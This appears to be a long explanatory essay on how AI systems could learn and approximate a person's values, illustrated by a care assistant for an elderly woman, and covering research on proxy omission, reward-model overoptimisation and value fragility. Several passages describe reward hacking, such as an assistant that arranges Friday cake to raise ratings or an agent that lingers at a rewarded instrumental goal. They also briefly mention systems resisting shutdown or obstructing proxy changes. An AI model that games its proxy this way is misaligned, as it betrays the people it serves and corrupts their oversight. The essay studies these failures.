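Wentworth starts from the objection that a perfect simulation of the woman's atoms would contain her values in the same sense that her body does, but nobody would know where in the simulation to look. Finding a tree in a simulation of atoms poses the same problem, yet image-recognition networks develop internal features that respond to trees without anyone having defined a tree in terms of atoms. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that would help many different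 systems make predictions. What people want is also useful for predicting what they do and write, so he thought it about 70 per cent likely that a broad range of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a simple form.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because writing is also behaviour. But people constantly write about one another's wants and mistakes, and a system that predicts their writing has to model the assumptions they use. It can learn that most people would sooner call the woman proud than say she secretly wants to fall. Somebody still has to decide that the assistant should use this ordinary concept of wanting, and that decision is a normative assumption.

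Some evidence suggests that language models represent broad moral categories in a simple form. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that researchers can read these categories from a model's internal activity using a weighted sum, particularly in the middle layers. It also cites evidence that these representations can be brittle. Models sometimes endorse a principle but contradict it when judging a concrete case, or change their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

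### An early test of human-like categories

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether a system learns values faster and more safely if it groups actions as people do. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People in the United States rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other participants rated how similar pairs of actions were.

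The researchers then gave simple learning agents similarity ratings from various language models. Over 1,000 steps, each agent chose from random selections of actions and received a noisy version of the human rating for each choice. It learned with only 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

Agents did better on the unseen actions when their similarity ratings were more like people's. For morality, human-likeness correlated with average score at 0.63 and with the number of bad actions (those rated below 50) at −0.69. During learning, agents with more human-like ratings sometimes took more bad actions, but these were mostly just under the cut-off, and the agents took far fewer severely bad ones. Human-like ratings gave no benefit on unseen actions when the agents were learning how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty varies so much between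 people.

The most important factor was whether an agent related new actions to familiar ones the way people did. The woman who refused the walking frame might also refuse a bath rail, because both are mobility aids, or a medical alert bracelet, because both show other people that she is unwell. An assistant that groups these things differently than she does will correctly observe that she refused the frame but wrongly predict what else she would refuse.

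The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. When Wynn and colleagues used chat models as the agents, most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, so the task was already too easy to reveal differences between them. Later studies have asked models to predict human judgements directly.

### What current models get right and wrong

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviours were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario, and asked language models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat between 96 and 99 per cent of participants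 when the models had to answer in whole numbers, as the participants did.

The comparison favors the models a little, because they had to predict an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who thinks whistling in a lift is fine hasn't made an error, but their distance from the average counts against them. Still, the result is strong evidence that models can predict the usual American view of everyday conduct.

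People gave reading in church about 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema far too low, although it is the considerate way to talk there. The models also tended to err in the same direction (their errors had correlations of 0.29 to 0.60), so a designer who uses one model to check another will miss some of the mistakes they share.

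Models do less well when people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and reworded them to make models less likely to recognise them. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the best single models. It was small where people largely agreed, but where people split almost evenly, it reached about 34 points for the GPT models. In those cases, even the best models often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

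The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. When the researchers prompted models with values that people tend to raise about the topic, the match with human judgements improved by 64.3 per cent. So the models could use a wider range of values, but identifying which ones to use required human data.

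The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar flattening in studies based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models share people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people are more graded in theirs. The language of the prompt also changes how well the models' judgements match people's.

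A model can reach a correct verdict for a mistaken reason. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In one case, someone asked whether they should pay at a toll booth says no, because they stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but most of the annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. As reasons for their judgments of excuses, the models also chose promise-keeping much less often than people did, and harm and disrespect more often.

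This could matter in the woman's home if the assistant has promised not to tell her daughter about a stumble. If it classes telling as disrespectful, it may decide that a tactful message would be all right, but tact won't help if it classes telling as breaking a promise. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because the annotators came from a small Central European pool and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Still, the toll-booth case is enough to show that agreement on a verdict doesn't guarantee agreement on the reasons.

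Newer models are not necessarily closer to people on every measure. Earlier work found that larger models matched people's moral and political values better, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' moral priorities moved further from those of a representative human sample as the models became more capable.

### From people in general to one person

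The assistant has to serve a particular woman, and most of these results concern averages. Researchers have tried to close this gap with digital twins, models that use a person's real answers to predict their answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results for twins based on interviews. Their builders divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks, so a score of 1 means the twin predicted the person's answers as well as the person's earlier answers did. On a general social survey, interview-based twins scored 0.83, and those that also used surveys scored 0.86. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so those facts accounted for most of the accuracy. On economic games, which involve actual choices, the score was 0.66.

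Other results are less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins captured individual people only minimally better than personas with no personal information, and that their answers varied too little between people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns against relying on twins for information about cognitive biases, change over time or differences between people unless specific evidence supports that use. An assistant needs to know about all three to distinguish the woman's preferences from her mistakes.

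A language model can therefore make good first guesses about her, but they shouldn't be treated as final. For example, it can suggest that she finds the frame embarrassing, but the assistant should quickly drop that guess if she says that the frame just doesn't fit through the bathroom door.

### Knowing what someone values and acting on it

Good predictions of human values don't show that a system will act on those values, because knowing them helps a system pursue whatever goal it has. A con artist, for example, may understand a lonely woman's values better than her doctor does.

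In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave an agent people's ratings of how similar actions are, but rewarded it for choosing actions with long descriptions. During learning it averaged about 70 points out of 100, compared with 80 when the reward was based on morality. Grouping actions as people do helped the agent learn morality, but it didn't stop the agent from pursuing an arbitrary goal when rewarded for doing so.

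Wentworth acknowledges that this is the weakest step in his argument. Suppose designers take a system that already has a concept of human values and train it on a proxy, such as people's ratings of its actions. The system could score well by using that concept to predict what people will rate highly. Training would then connect the concept to the system's behaviour, which Wentworth calls alignment by default. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, and the whole path about a 10 per cent chance in the short term.

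He worries that training may teach the system to pursue the proxy itself. Ratings come from people who are busy, in a particular mood and unable to see everything. A capable system can model these influences too, and a model of how people produce ratings predicts the ratings better than a model of their values does. Suppose the woman rates her care every Friday. An assistant that serves what she values will score fairly well, but one that arranges for cake on Fridays will score higher, and more ratings of the same kind would only increase its advantage.

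The measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the first part of Wentworth's argument, at least for widely shared values. They don't test the second part, because the researchers asked models to predict or judge, not to act when acting would reduce their reward. Bostrom's sealed envelope has the opposite weakness, since it gives a system the goal of serving someone's values before it has learned what they are. A designer could try to combine the two by treating the language model's guesses as evidence about what is in the envelope.

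### What the first account has to contain

The first account can leave out most of the woman's values, but later steps must be able to improve it. It needs some rankings that are probably right, such as that she would rather not fall again. Many will be partial preferences, which are comparisons that hold only in a particular setting, and a later step has to combine them. Each ranking should include its source and how certain it is. Otherwise, the assistant can't distinguish whether "she finds the frame embarrassing" came from her or was generated by a language model from generalizations about older women, and it has no basis for choosing between conflicting rankings.

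The account also has to show where it is incomplete. If it doesn't mention companionship, the assistant should treat the importance of companionship as unknown. Treating it as zero would turn the account into the kind of proxy that leads the assistant to sacrifice whatever the account omits.

The account's normative assumptions should also be explicit. If it records that the assistant counts dismay as a sign of a mistake, someone can object that the woman is dismayed by every change in her routine, including those she later likes. If the assumption is hidden in a formula, each new observation will seem to confirm it.

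Lastly, the account needs categories close enough to hers that a correction applies to the right cases. It should also roughly identify which actions she couldn't undo, because the assistant will be acting while it learns. How close the whole account must be is harder to say and depends on how the later corrections work. For the walking frame, a usable first entry might record that she refuses it and that nobody has yet asked her why. It might add that the reason is probably how the frame looks, judging by the supermarket trolley and by what is common among people her age.

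## Deciding which details may be left out

The first account of the woman's values leaves most of them out, and every later account will leave out some. Charlie Steiner compares this to choosing a fraction to stand for pi. The number 3 is easy to remember but imprecise, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still but harder to remember. An edging strip cut for a round table one metre across would be 14 centimetres too short using 3, about a millimetre too long using 22/7, and off by less than a thousandth of a millimetre using 355/113. None of these fractions is the true one, and the right choice depends on the job and on how much trouble the extra precision is worth.

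Steiner adds that an account of human values involves an enormous number of these trade-offs, while pi involves only one. Another difference is that anyone can calculate the error in 22/7 without caring about tables, but calling a detail of someone's life "negligible" is as much a value judgment as calling a side effect "important". A carer who ignores something as seemingly trivial as the order in which the woman likes to get dressed may make her feel like a patient in her own bedroom. The assistant therefore has to use its rough account to decide which parts of that account can stay rough.

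Which details can be left out depends on how the account will be used, just as the number of digits of pi needed depends on the calculation. An account used only to rank two carers can leave out everything the two have in common. To rearrange the woman's whole week, the assistant needs a fuller account, because the new arrangement may change things that the simpler one leaves out.

### What happens to a value that the account omits

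*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an omission like this does harm. It describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each with a lowest possible level $b_i$. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

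Their first theorem is the result given in the first section, that maximising a proxy drives whatever it omits to its lowest level. It applies if the world settles into a final state. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its lowest level in that state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final. The robot has no preference against the omitted attribute and lowers it only to free resources.

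This does not always leave people worse off, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. One condition is that, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The other condition is that some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, however bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a converse, that without compactness the robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

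Compactness is common when returns diminish. To measure this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is how much utility a person gains when a little more of the shared resources goes to attribute $i$. If an attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, optimising a proxy can bring real gains at first and then cost more than it is worth.

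They illustrate this with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

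The model assumes that attributes always compete for resources, but often they don't. A carer who helps the woman bathe also talks to her, so an assistant that books more of these visits for safety will also give her more company. Once these easy gains run out and the assistant starts looking for carers who can fit in an extra safety check by talking less, safety and company compete again. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2020, but its meta-review recorded concerns about whether the results apply to current systems and whether the conditions were clear enough.

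### Giving a value the wrong weight

An account can also include a value but get its importance wrong. Suppose the woman has nine hours of help a week to divide between safety, company and the gardening that lets her feel independent. All three matter equally to her, and the value of her week is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. The assistant knows this formula, except that it may give company the wrong weight or leave it out. The table also shows the results when both her values and the assistant's formula use natural logarithms instead of square roots.

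| What the assistant does with company | Hours for safety, gardening and company (square roots) | Value | Hours for safety, gardening and company (logarithms) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it the proper weight | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.30 |
| Gives it a quarter of the proper weight | 4.36, 4.36, 0.27 | 4.70 | 4, 4, 1 | 2.77 |
| Omits it | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | unboundedly low |

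With square roots, omitting company reduces the value of her week by 18 per cent, while giving it a quarter of its proper weight reduces the value by about 10 per cent. She then gets only 16 minutes of company, but the first few minutes add the most value. With logarithms, the difference is much larger, because the logarithm falls without limit as the hours approach zero, so no amount of safety or gardening can make up for having no company at all. If company had even a hundredth of its proper weight, she would get nearly three minutes of it, and her week would be very bad, but the loss would be finite.

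The logarithm suits things that people cannot do without, such as food or essential medicine, and the square root suits things they would only miss. The assistant may not know which kind company is for this woman, but in this example it doesn't need to, because a low weight is better than an omission under either formula. A wrong weight is usually safer than an omission, so if the assistant has some reason to think that something matters to her, it should include it with a rough weight instead of waiting for an accurate one.

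The rule has exceptions. One is a weight that is far too high. If company gets $w$ times its proper weight, the square-root value of the woman's week is

$$\frac{3(2 + w)}{\sqrt{2 + w^2}}.$$

At $w = 4$ this is 4.24, exactly what she would get if the assistant forgot about company. For larger $w$, she would be better off if it had forgotten about company. At ten times the proper weight, the value is only 3.56, because company takes up nearly all of her help.

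Another exception is an account that ignores diminishing returns. Suppose the assistant gives every hour of safety 1 point, every hour of gardening 0.99 and every hour of company 0.98. These weights are almost perfect, but the highest score comes from spending all nine hours on safety, and by the square-root formula that week is worth only 3. She would do better with an assistant that left out company entirely but counted a fifth hour of safety checks as worth less than the first.

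The rule also fails for things that are useful only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a valuable final goal and an instrumental goal that helps it get there. Reaching the final goal earns a large proxy reward, $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy mistakenly gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there for good, collecting, for example, an average of $M/20$. Similarly, an assistant that gives itself a little credit for having a carer on standby might keep one on standby every day and never send her. All of the carer's value comes from her visits, so having her on standby should get zero weight, and it would be right to leave that item out.

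### Which values can wait

Nobody can give a rough weight to something they have not thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways of limiting the harm from these gaps. The first requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Then, if the proxy is right about the attributes it includes, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. An assistant under this rule could look for safer ways to use the hours it already spends on safety, but it could not cut the neighbour's visits to make room for more checks. However, it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down, which is difficult.

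The second is to let the person replace the proxy as circumstances change. This is not enough alone, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The best policy with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing, and lowers an omitted attribute only to use the resources elsewhere, the proxy can safely include just the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity. Any rise in that proxy then makes the person better off, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. When the world has moved further, the person chooses a new set of attributes.

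The details the assistant can leave out therefore depend on what the woman already has. Suppose she gets seven hours of safety checks a week, one hour of gardening and one hour of company. If value grows with the square root of hours, an extra hour of safety checks is worth much less to her than an extra hour of gardening or company. The assistant can leave safety out of its current goal even though she cares about it as much as company, provided it puts safety back before the checks become scarce.

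Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two methods eventually leads to the best possible state. At each step the proxy includes only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, while the robot keeps all the others fixed. In the woman's case, the assistant would first balance safety against company, giving her four hours of each and one of gardening. This raises the value of her week from 4.65 to 5.00. Balancing safety against gardening then raises it to 5.16, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to the maximum of 5.20.

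The proof requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and not to obstruct them when they change the proxy. Someone also has to know which attribute is the most sensitive. That is easier than writing a full account, since the woman may be able to say what she would like a little more of this week even if she can't list everything she values. But asking her this won't reveal something she takes for granted until it is gone.

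### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky has argued that at the largest scale even a small omission could be fatal. He calls value fragile, meaning that a future which does not inherit human values in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". In his examples, a powerful system whose values omitted boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever, and one whose values omitted contact with reality might put everyone in a simulation. A system whose values omitted consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

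Katja Grace has objected that these are very specific kinds of small differences. All of them are omissions, which were also especially harmful in the care example, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a value is present with the wrong weight. But Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. He asks us to imagine an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, and says that if random changes got into it, the value of the future built from it would fall rapidly.

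In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for an argument to support the broader claim. The closest he found is a form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a slightly wrong account of someone's values agrees well with their true values across the options people usually face. A system that optimises extremely hard will search a vastly larger set of options, where the agreement may break down. If it does, a perfect score on the wrong account is no evidence of real value, and we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to most of us. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down.

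He also points out that the argument would apply to people as well as AI systems, since people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in a simulation, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But taken to the extreme, classical utilitarianism leads to a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarianism to an empty one. If any small difference ruins everything, almost everybody's ideal future is worthless to almost everybody else. A person would even have to worry that reading a book might change their values slightly and so ruin the future by their present standards.

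Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and expects that a great many people would produce a future far better than a worthless one. One could explain this by claiming that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, but he regards that as a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. Otherwise, some imperfect values must still lead to good outcomes under strong optimisation, and we can't tell which ones from the argument for fragility.

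Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point about a single person. His brother cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. If his brother became a superintelligent dictator, Turner thinks his own future would still contain a lot of value, although the arrangement might be bad for other reasons. Turner therefore thinks the argument that imperfect values always end in disaster is flawed, because otherwise either his brother's care for him would have to be perfect or that future would have to be worthless.

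Turner accepts that choosing the best-looking option can go badly. In his example, a raffle winner can choose one prize, either a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates are typically off by 1 for the book and by 4 for each widget. With ten widgets, at least one will look better than the book about 13 per cent of the time. With a hundred, this rises to about 68 per cent, because there are more chances for a large error. But Turner says that he wouldn't rate a trillion plans and carry out the top one, because he knows that this favours plans that only look good, and that he wouldn't choose to become someone who did.

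Turner's evidence is introspection about a situation that nobody has been in, and he later described his presentation as somewhat confused. One could also object that evolution shaped the care between relatives over a very long time. Turner answers that this explains where the care came from, but not how it can be imperfect and still hold up. The example still counts against the claim that imperfect values must end in a worthless future. Whether it is reassuring about a particular AI system depends on how that system makes decisions, especially whether it searches for the plan with the highest score.

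### Recognisable disasters

Armstrong's research agenda sets out an idealised procedure for combining all of a person's preferences into one utility function. He expects any version a real system could compute to differ from the ideal in many formal ways. But he argues that a world chosen using a poor approximation could still rank very highly under the ideal version, because the approximation would avoid terrible outcomes.

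Armstrong's example is an AI system that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Most people's preferences clearly don't support total loneliness, and Armstrong reasons that if we can see this, a very intelligent system can too. He finds it hard to think of a disaster that people would clearly see goes against their values but that such a system would not, although he advises caution with arguments of this kind. The assistant could misjudge how many hours of gardening the woman wants, and even how she ranks hundreds of possible weeks, and still know that she must not spend every week alone.

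A commenter on the agenda asked how the system's intelligence could help if a separate procedure works out the preferences and passes the result to the system. Armstrong's argument requires the system itself to approximate the ideal procedure. The commenter then asked how to give a system that goal, and how anyone could be confident that the ideal procedure captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to other parts of the agenda and acknowledged that both questions needed more research.

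Within those limits, current evidence gives Armstrong's argument some support. The last section described language models that predict widely shared judgements better than almost any individual can, and judgements that rule out disasters are among the most widely shared. But that section also showed that a system can know what people value without acting on it. The argument is weaker, too, for disasters people would not recognise. For example, a future that had lost something like boredom might look fine in any description a person could check.

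The precision a system needs also depends on its job. In a later essay responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith grants the fragility claim for systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can. He makes a possible exception for goals that get something exactly right and give it real weight, which fits the rule about weights and omissions. But he thinks designers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that these can tolerate more error. Such a system is safe mostly because it tends to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and it can do this without an accurate picture of the ideal future.

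Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. The system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. A system that also has long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover, and people will find it harder to predict how strange motives will apply to a new case. He also says relying on such motives in systems smarter than people seems extremely dangerous.

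### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

When neither account of people's values is accurate enough, the more accurate one is not always safer, although it has seemed to be so far. A system that knows almost everything about people's values might produce what they hate most because of a single mistake, while a system that knows nothing about those values has no particular reason to do so.

Marklund and colleagues provide a scale for comparing these cases, from −1 for the worst outcomes to 1 for the best. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which leaves the world about as valuable as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximises an unrelated goal rearranges the world into something we would not recognise, typically with a value close to zero. But a robot that maximises the exact reverse of the designer's values, and so has a perfect account of them apart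 from a minus sign, will typically end up far below zero.

The middle robot is already catastrophic by the researchers' definition, so getting human values very wrong doesn't prevent catastrophe. They also say their claim about the last robot typically holds, but they don't prove it. Still, the reasoning extends to smaller mistakes. A system that doesn't care about people may leave no people in the future, and so no suffering. But a system that cares that people exist and stay alive, and is wrong about what makes their lives worth living, could keep a great many people alive in misery.

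The harm to the woman depends on whether the assistant can leave her worse off than neglect would. If it gives company a negative weight but controls only the nine hours of help, she gets no company from it, just as if it had left company out. If it also answers her door and telephone, it can turn her neighbour away. The assistant could easily give company a negative weight by misreading a single complaint about a visitor who stayed too long.

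An error in the size of a weight often does little harm, while an error in its sign can be worse than knowing nothing. This is not a reason to prefer a vaguer account, but it suggests that signs deserve the most checking, and that a correction which reverses a strong preference needs better evidence than one which adjusts its strength.

### How hard a system can push an approximation

The theorems and thought experiments mostly concern systems that optimise without limit. For more limited systems, Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a very small amount of information about the designer's values is enough to build a proxy that improves on an uninformed policy, as long as the system stays close enough to that policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law does not specify how close the system must stay, and researchers have tried to measure this in language models.

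*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how true quality changes as a system optimises a learned proxy for it. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter scoring model, called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of responses and trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's responses against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

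They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gets higher proxy scores. In both cases the researchers measured how far the system had moved from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let $d$ be the square root of that divergence. The gold score closely followed

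$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and the proxy's own score keeps rising after the gold score starts to drop. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

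Gao and colleagues also examined what kind of error caused the gold score to decline. If a proxy is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores also have higher true scores on average, though the gain in true score is smaller than the gain in proxy score. Such noise can't explain the decline, so the proxies must also have had errors of another kind, such as errors that are larger on more unusual responses.

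Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalising movement away from the original behaviour worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise, even though they train a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate scoring model to exploit. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for one known flaw, the tendency to favour long answers, did not cure the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that repairing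 a well-known omission does little about the others.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the system may reach, the greatest gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

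They derived this from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true score. The limit arises because a system can benefit from its data only by choosing among responses it has data about, and the best of $M$ random scores rises very slowly with $M$. They then tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

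According to the formula, how much optimisation an approximation can support grows with the logarithm of the evidence behind it. Optimising less than that wastes some of what the system has learned, and optimising more risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter. As in the earlier experiments, a scoring model stands in for people, so the numbers would not apply directly to the woman's home. But if her assistant collects a hundred times as many ratings of the same kind, that justifies only a little more freedom to rearrange her life.

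## Using what is known to choose the next question

More ratings of the same kind would add little, so the assistant needs to ask the woman about something else. It can't ask about everything, because she would soon stop answering. But the rough account it already has contains clues about what is missing.

### Inferring values from other values

People care about far more things than their behaviour reveals. We can predict how a woman would react to a scorpion in her bedroom without ever having seen it happen. De Font-Reaulx (2025) uses this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* to introduce what he calls the value generalisation problem, which is to predict the rest of a person's values from the few they have shown. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable. A program that only chooses songs needs to predict what people think of songs, but a system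 that can change almost anything has to predict what they would think of events that have never happened.

Statistical methods can predict some preferences. Spotify, for example, uses data about other listeners to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach will scale, because many values depend on highly personal circumstances, and new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe have no precedents to learn from.

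He argues that people make such predictions by reasoning from one value to another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values good health. The reasoning also works in reverse. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and therefore that she doesn't want the flu.

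De Font-Reaulx suggests a formula for the value $V(o)$ that someone places on an outcome $o$. It adds the outcome's intrinsic value, $r(o)$, to the difference the outcome makes to other things the person cares about, $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

In its simple version, the impact on each $x$ comes to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x) - V(\neg x)]\,[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)],$$

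where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own. They have to describe causes. Homes with grab rails may see more falls, because people fit rails after falling, but this is no reason to dislike rails.

Suppose the assistant wonders whether the woman would want a sensor under the hall carpet that calls for help if she falls, a device she has never heard of. In the assistant's account of her values, not lying on the floor for hours is worth 100. She would expect the sensor to cut the chance of lying there for hours from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which is worth 8. She would also expect it to raise the chance that her daughter hears about her stumbles from 20 per cent to 90 per cent. She values her daughter hearing about them at −10, so this takes away 7 and leaves the sensor worth only 1 to her. If she already wore a pendant that had cut the risk to 3 per cent, the sensor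 would be worth −6.

The calculation also suggests what to ask next, because the prediction depends heavily on how much she minds her daughter knowing. The assistant should ask who she would want the sensor to call. A list of her likes and dislikes would not have pointed to that question. De Font-Reaulx makes the same complaint about utility functions, which can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps keep her free of flu. An algorithm that observes her getting the injection may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself.

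*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a system can avoid this mistake when it learns from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot heading left, and the other shows it heading towards the treasure. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first clip. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a system that assumes people's beliefs are correct will conclude that the left-hand edge is rewarding.

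Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip of $T$ steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward for each action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$, and $V$ is what the person expects to follow from the final state. The mistake about the grid ends up in $V$, which leaves $r$ to describe the goal. They prove that this works if some reward function captures the person's preferences and the person's choices fit some consistent picture of the future, even a false one. These are normative assumptions, like those behind any inference from behaviour.

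Separating goals from beliefs does not settle which of them a system should serve. For example, De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

A known value can also follow from more than one deeper value. The woman hated the idea of a live-in carer who would take over the cooking. She may care about running her own kitchen, or she may not want anyone else living in her house. Either would explain her dislike of the carer, but only the second would be a reason to reject a student lodger who would eat at the university and keep her company in the evenings. If the assistant picks the wrong explanation, it will also be wrong about house guests, night nurses and anything else it infers from it. When possible explanations have different implications like this, a question is probably worth asking.

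### What an instruction leaves open

The woman's instructions are another clue, especially if the assistant remembers when she gave them. She mentioned only safety, and she had recently fallen. An assistant that takes her literally will conclude that nothing else matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a stated goal as evidence about the intended one, and interpreting it in light of the situations the person had in mind.

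In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, prefer dirt paths and stay off the grass. She tests it where there is no lava and doesn't think to mention lava. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so unless the robot already had a reason to prefer one of the two functions, it should consider them equally likely to be what she intended.

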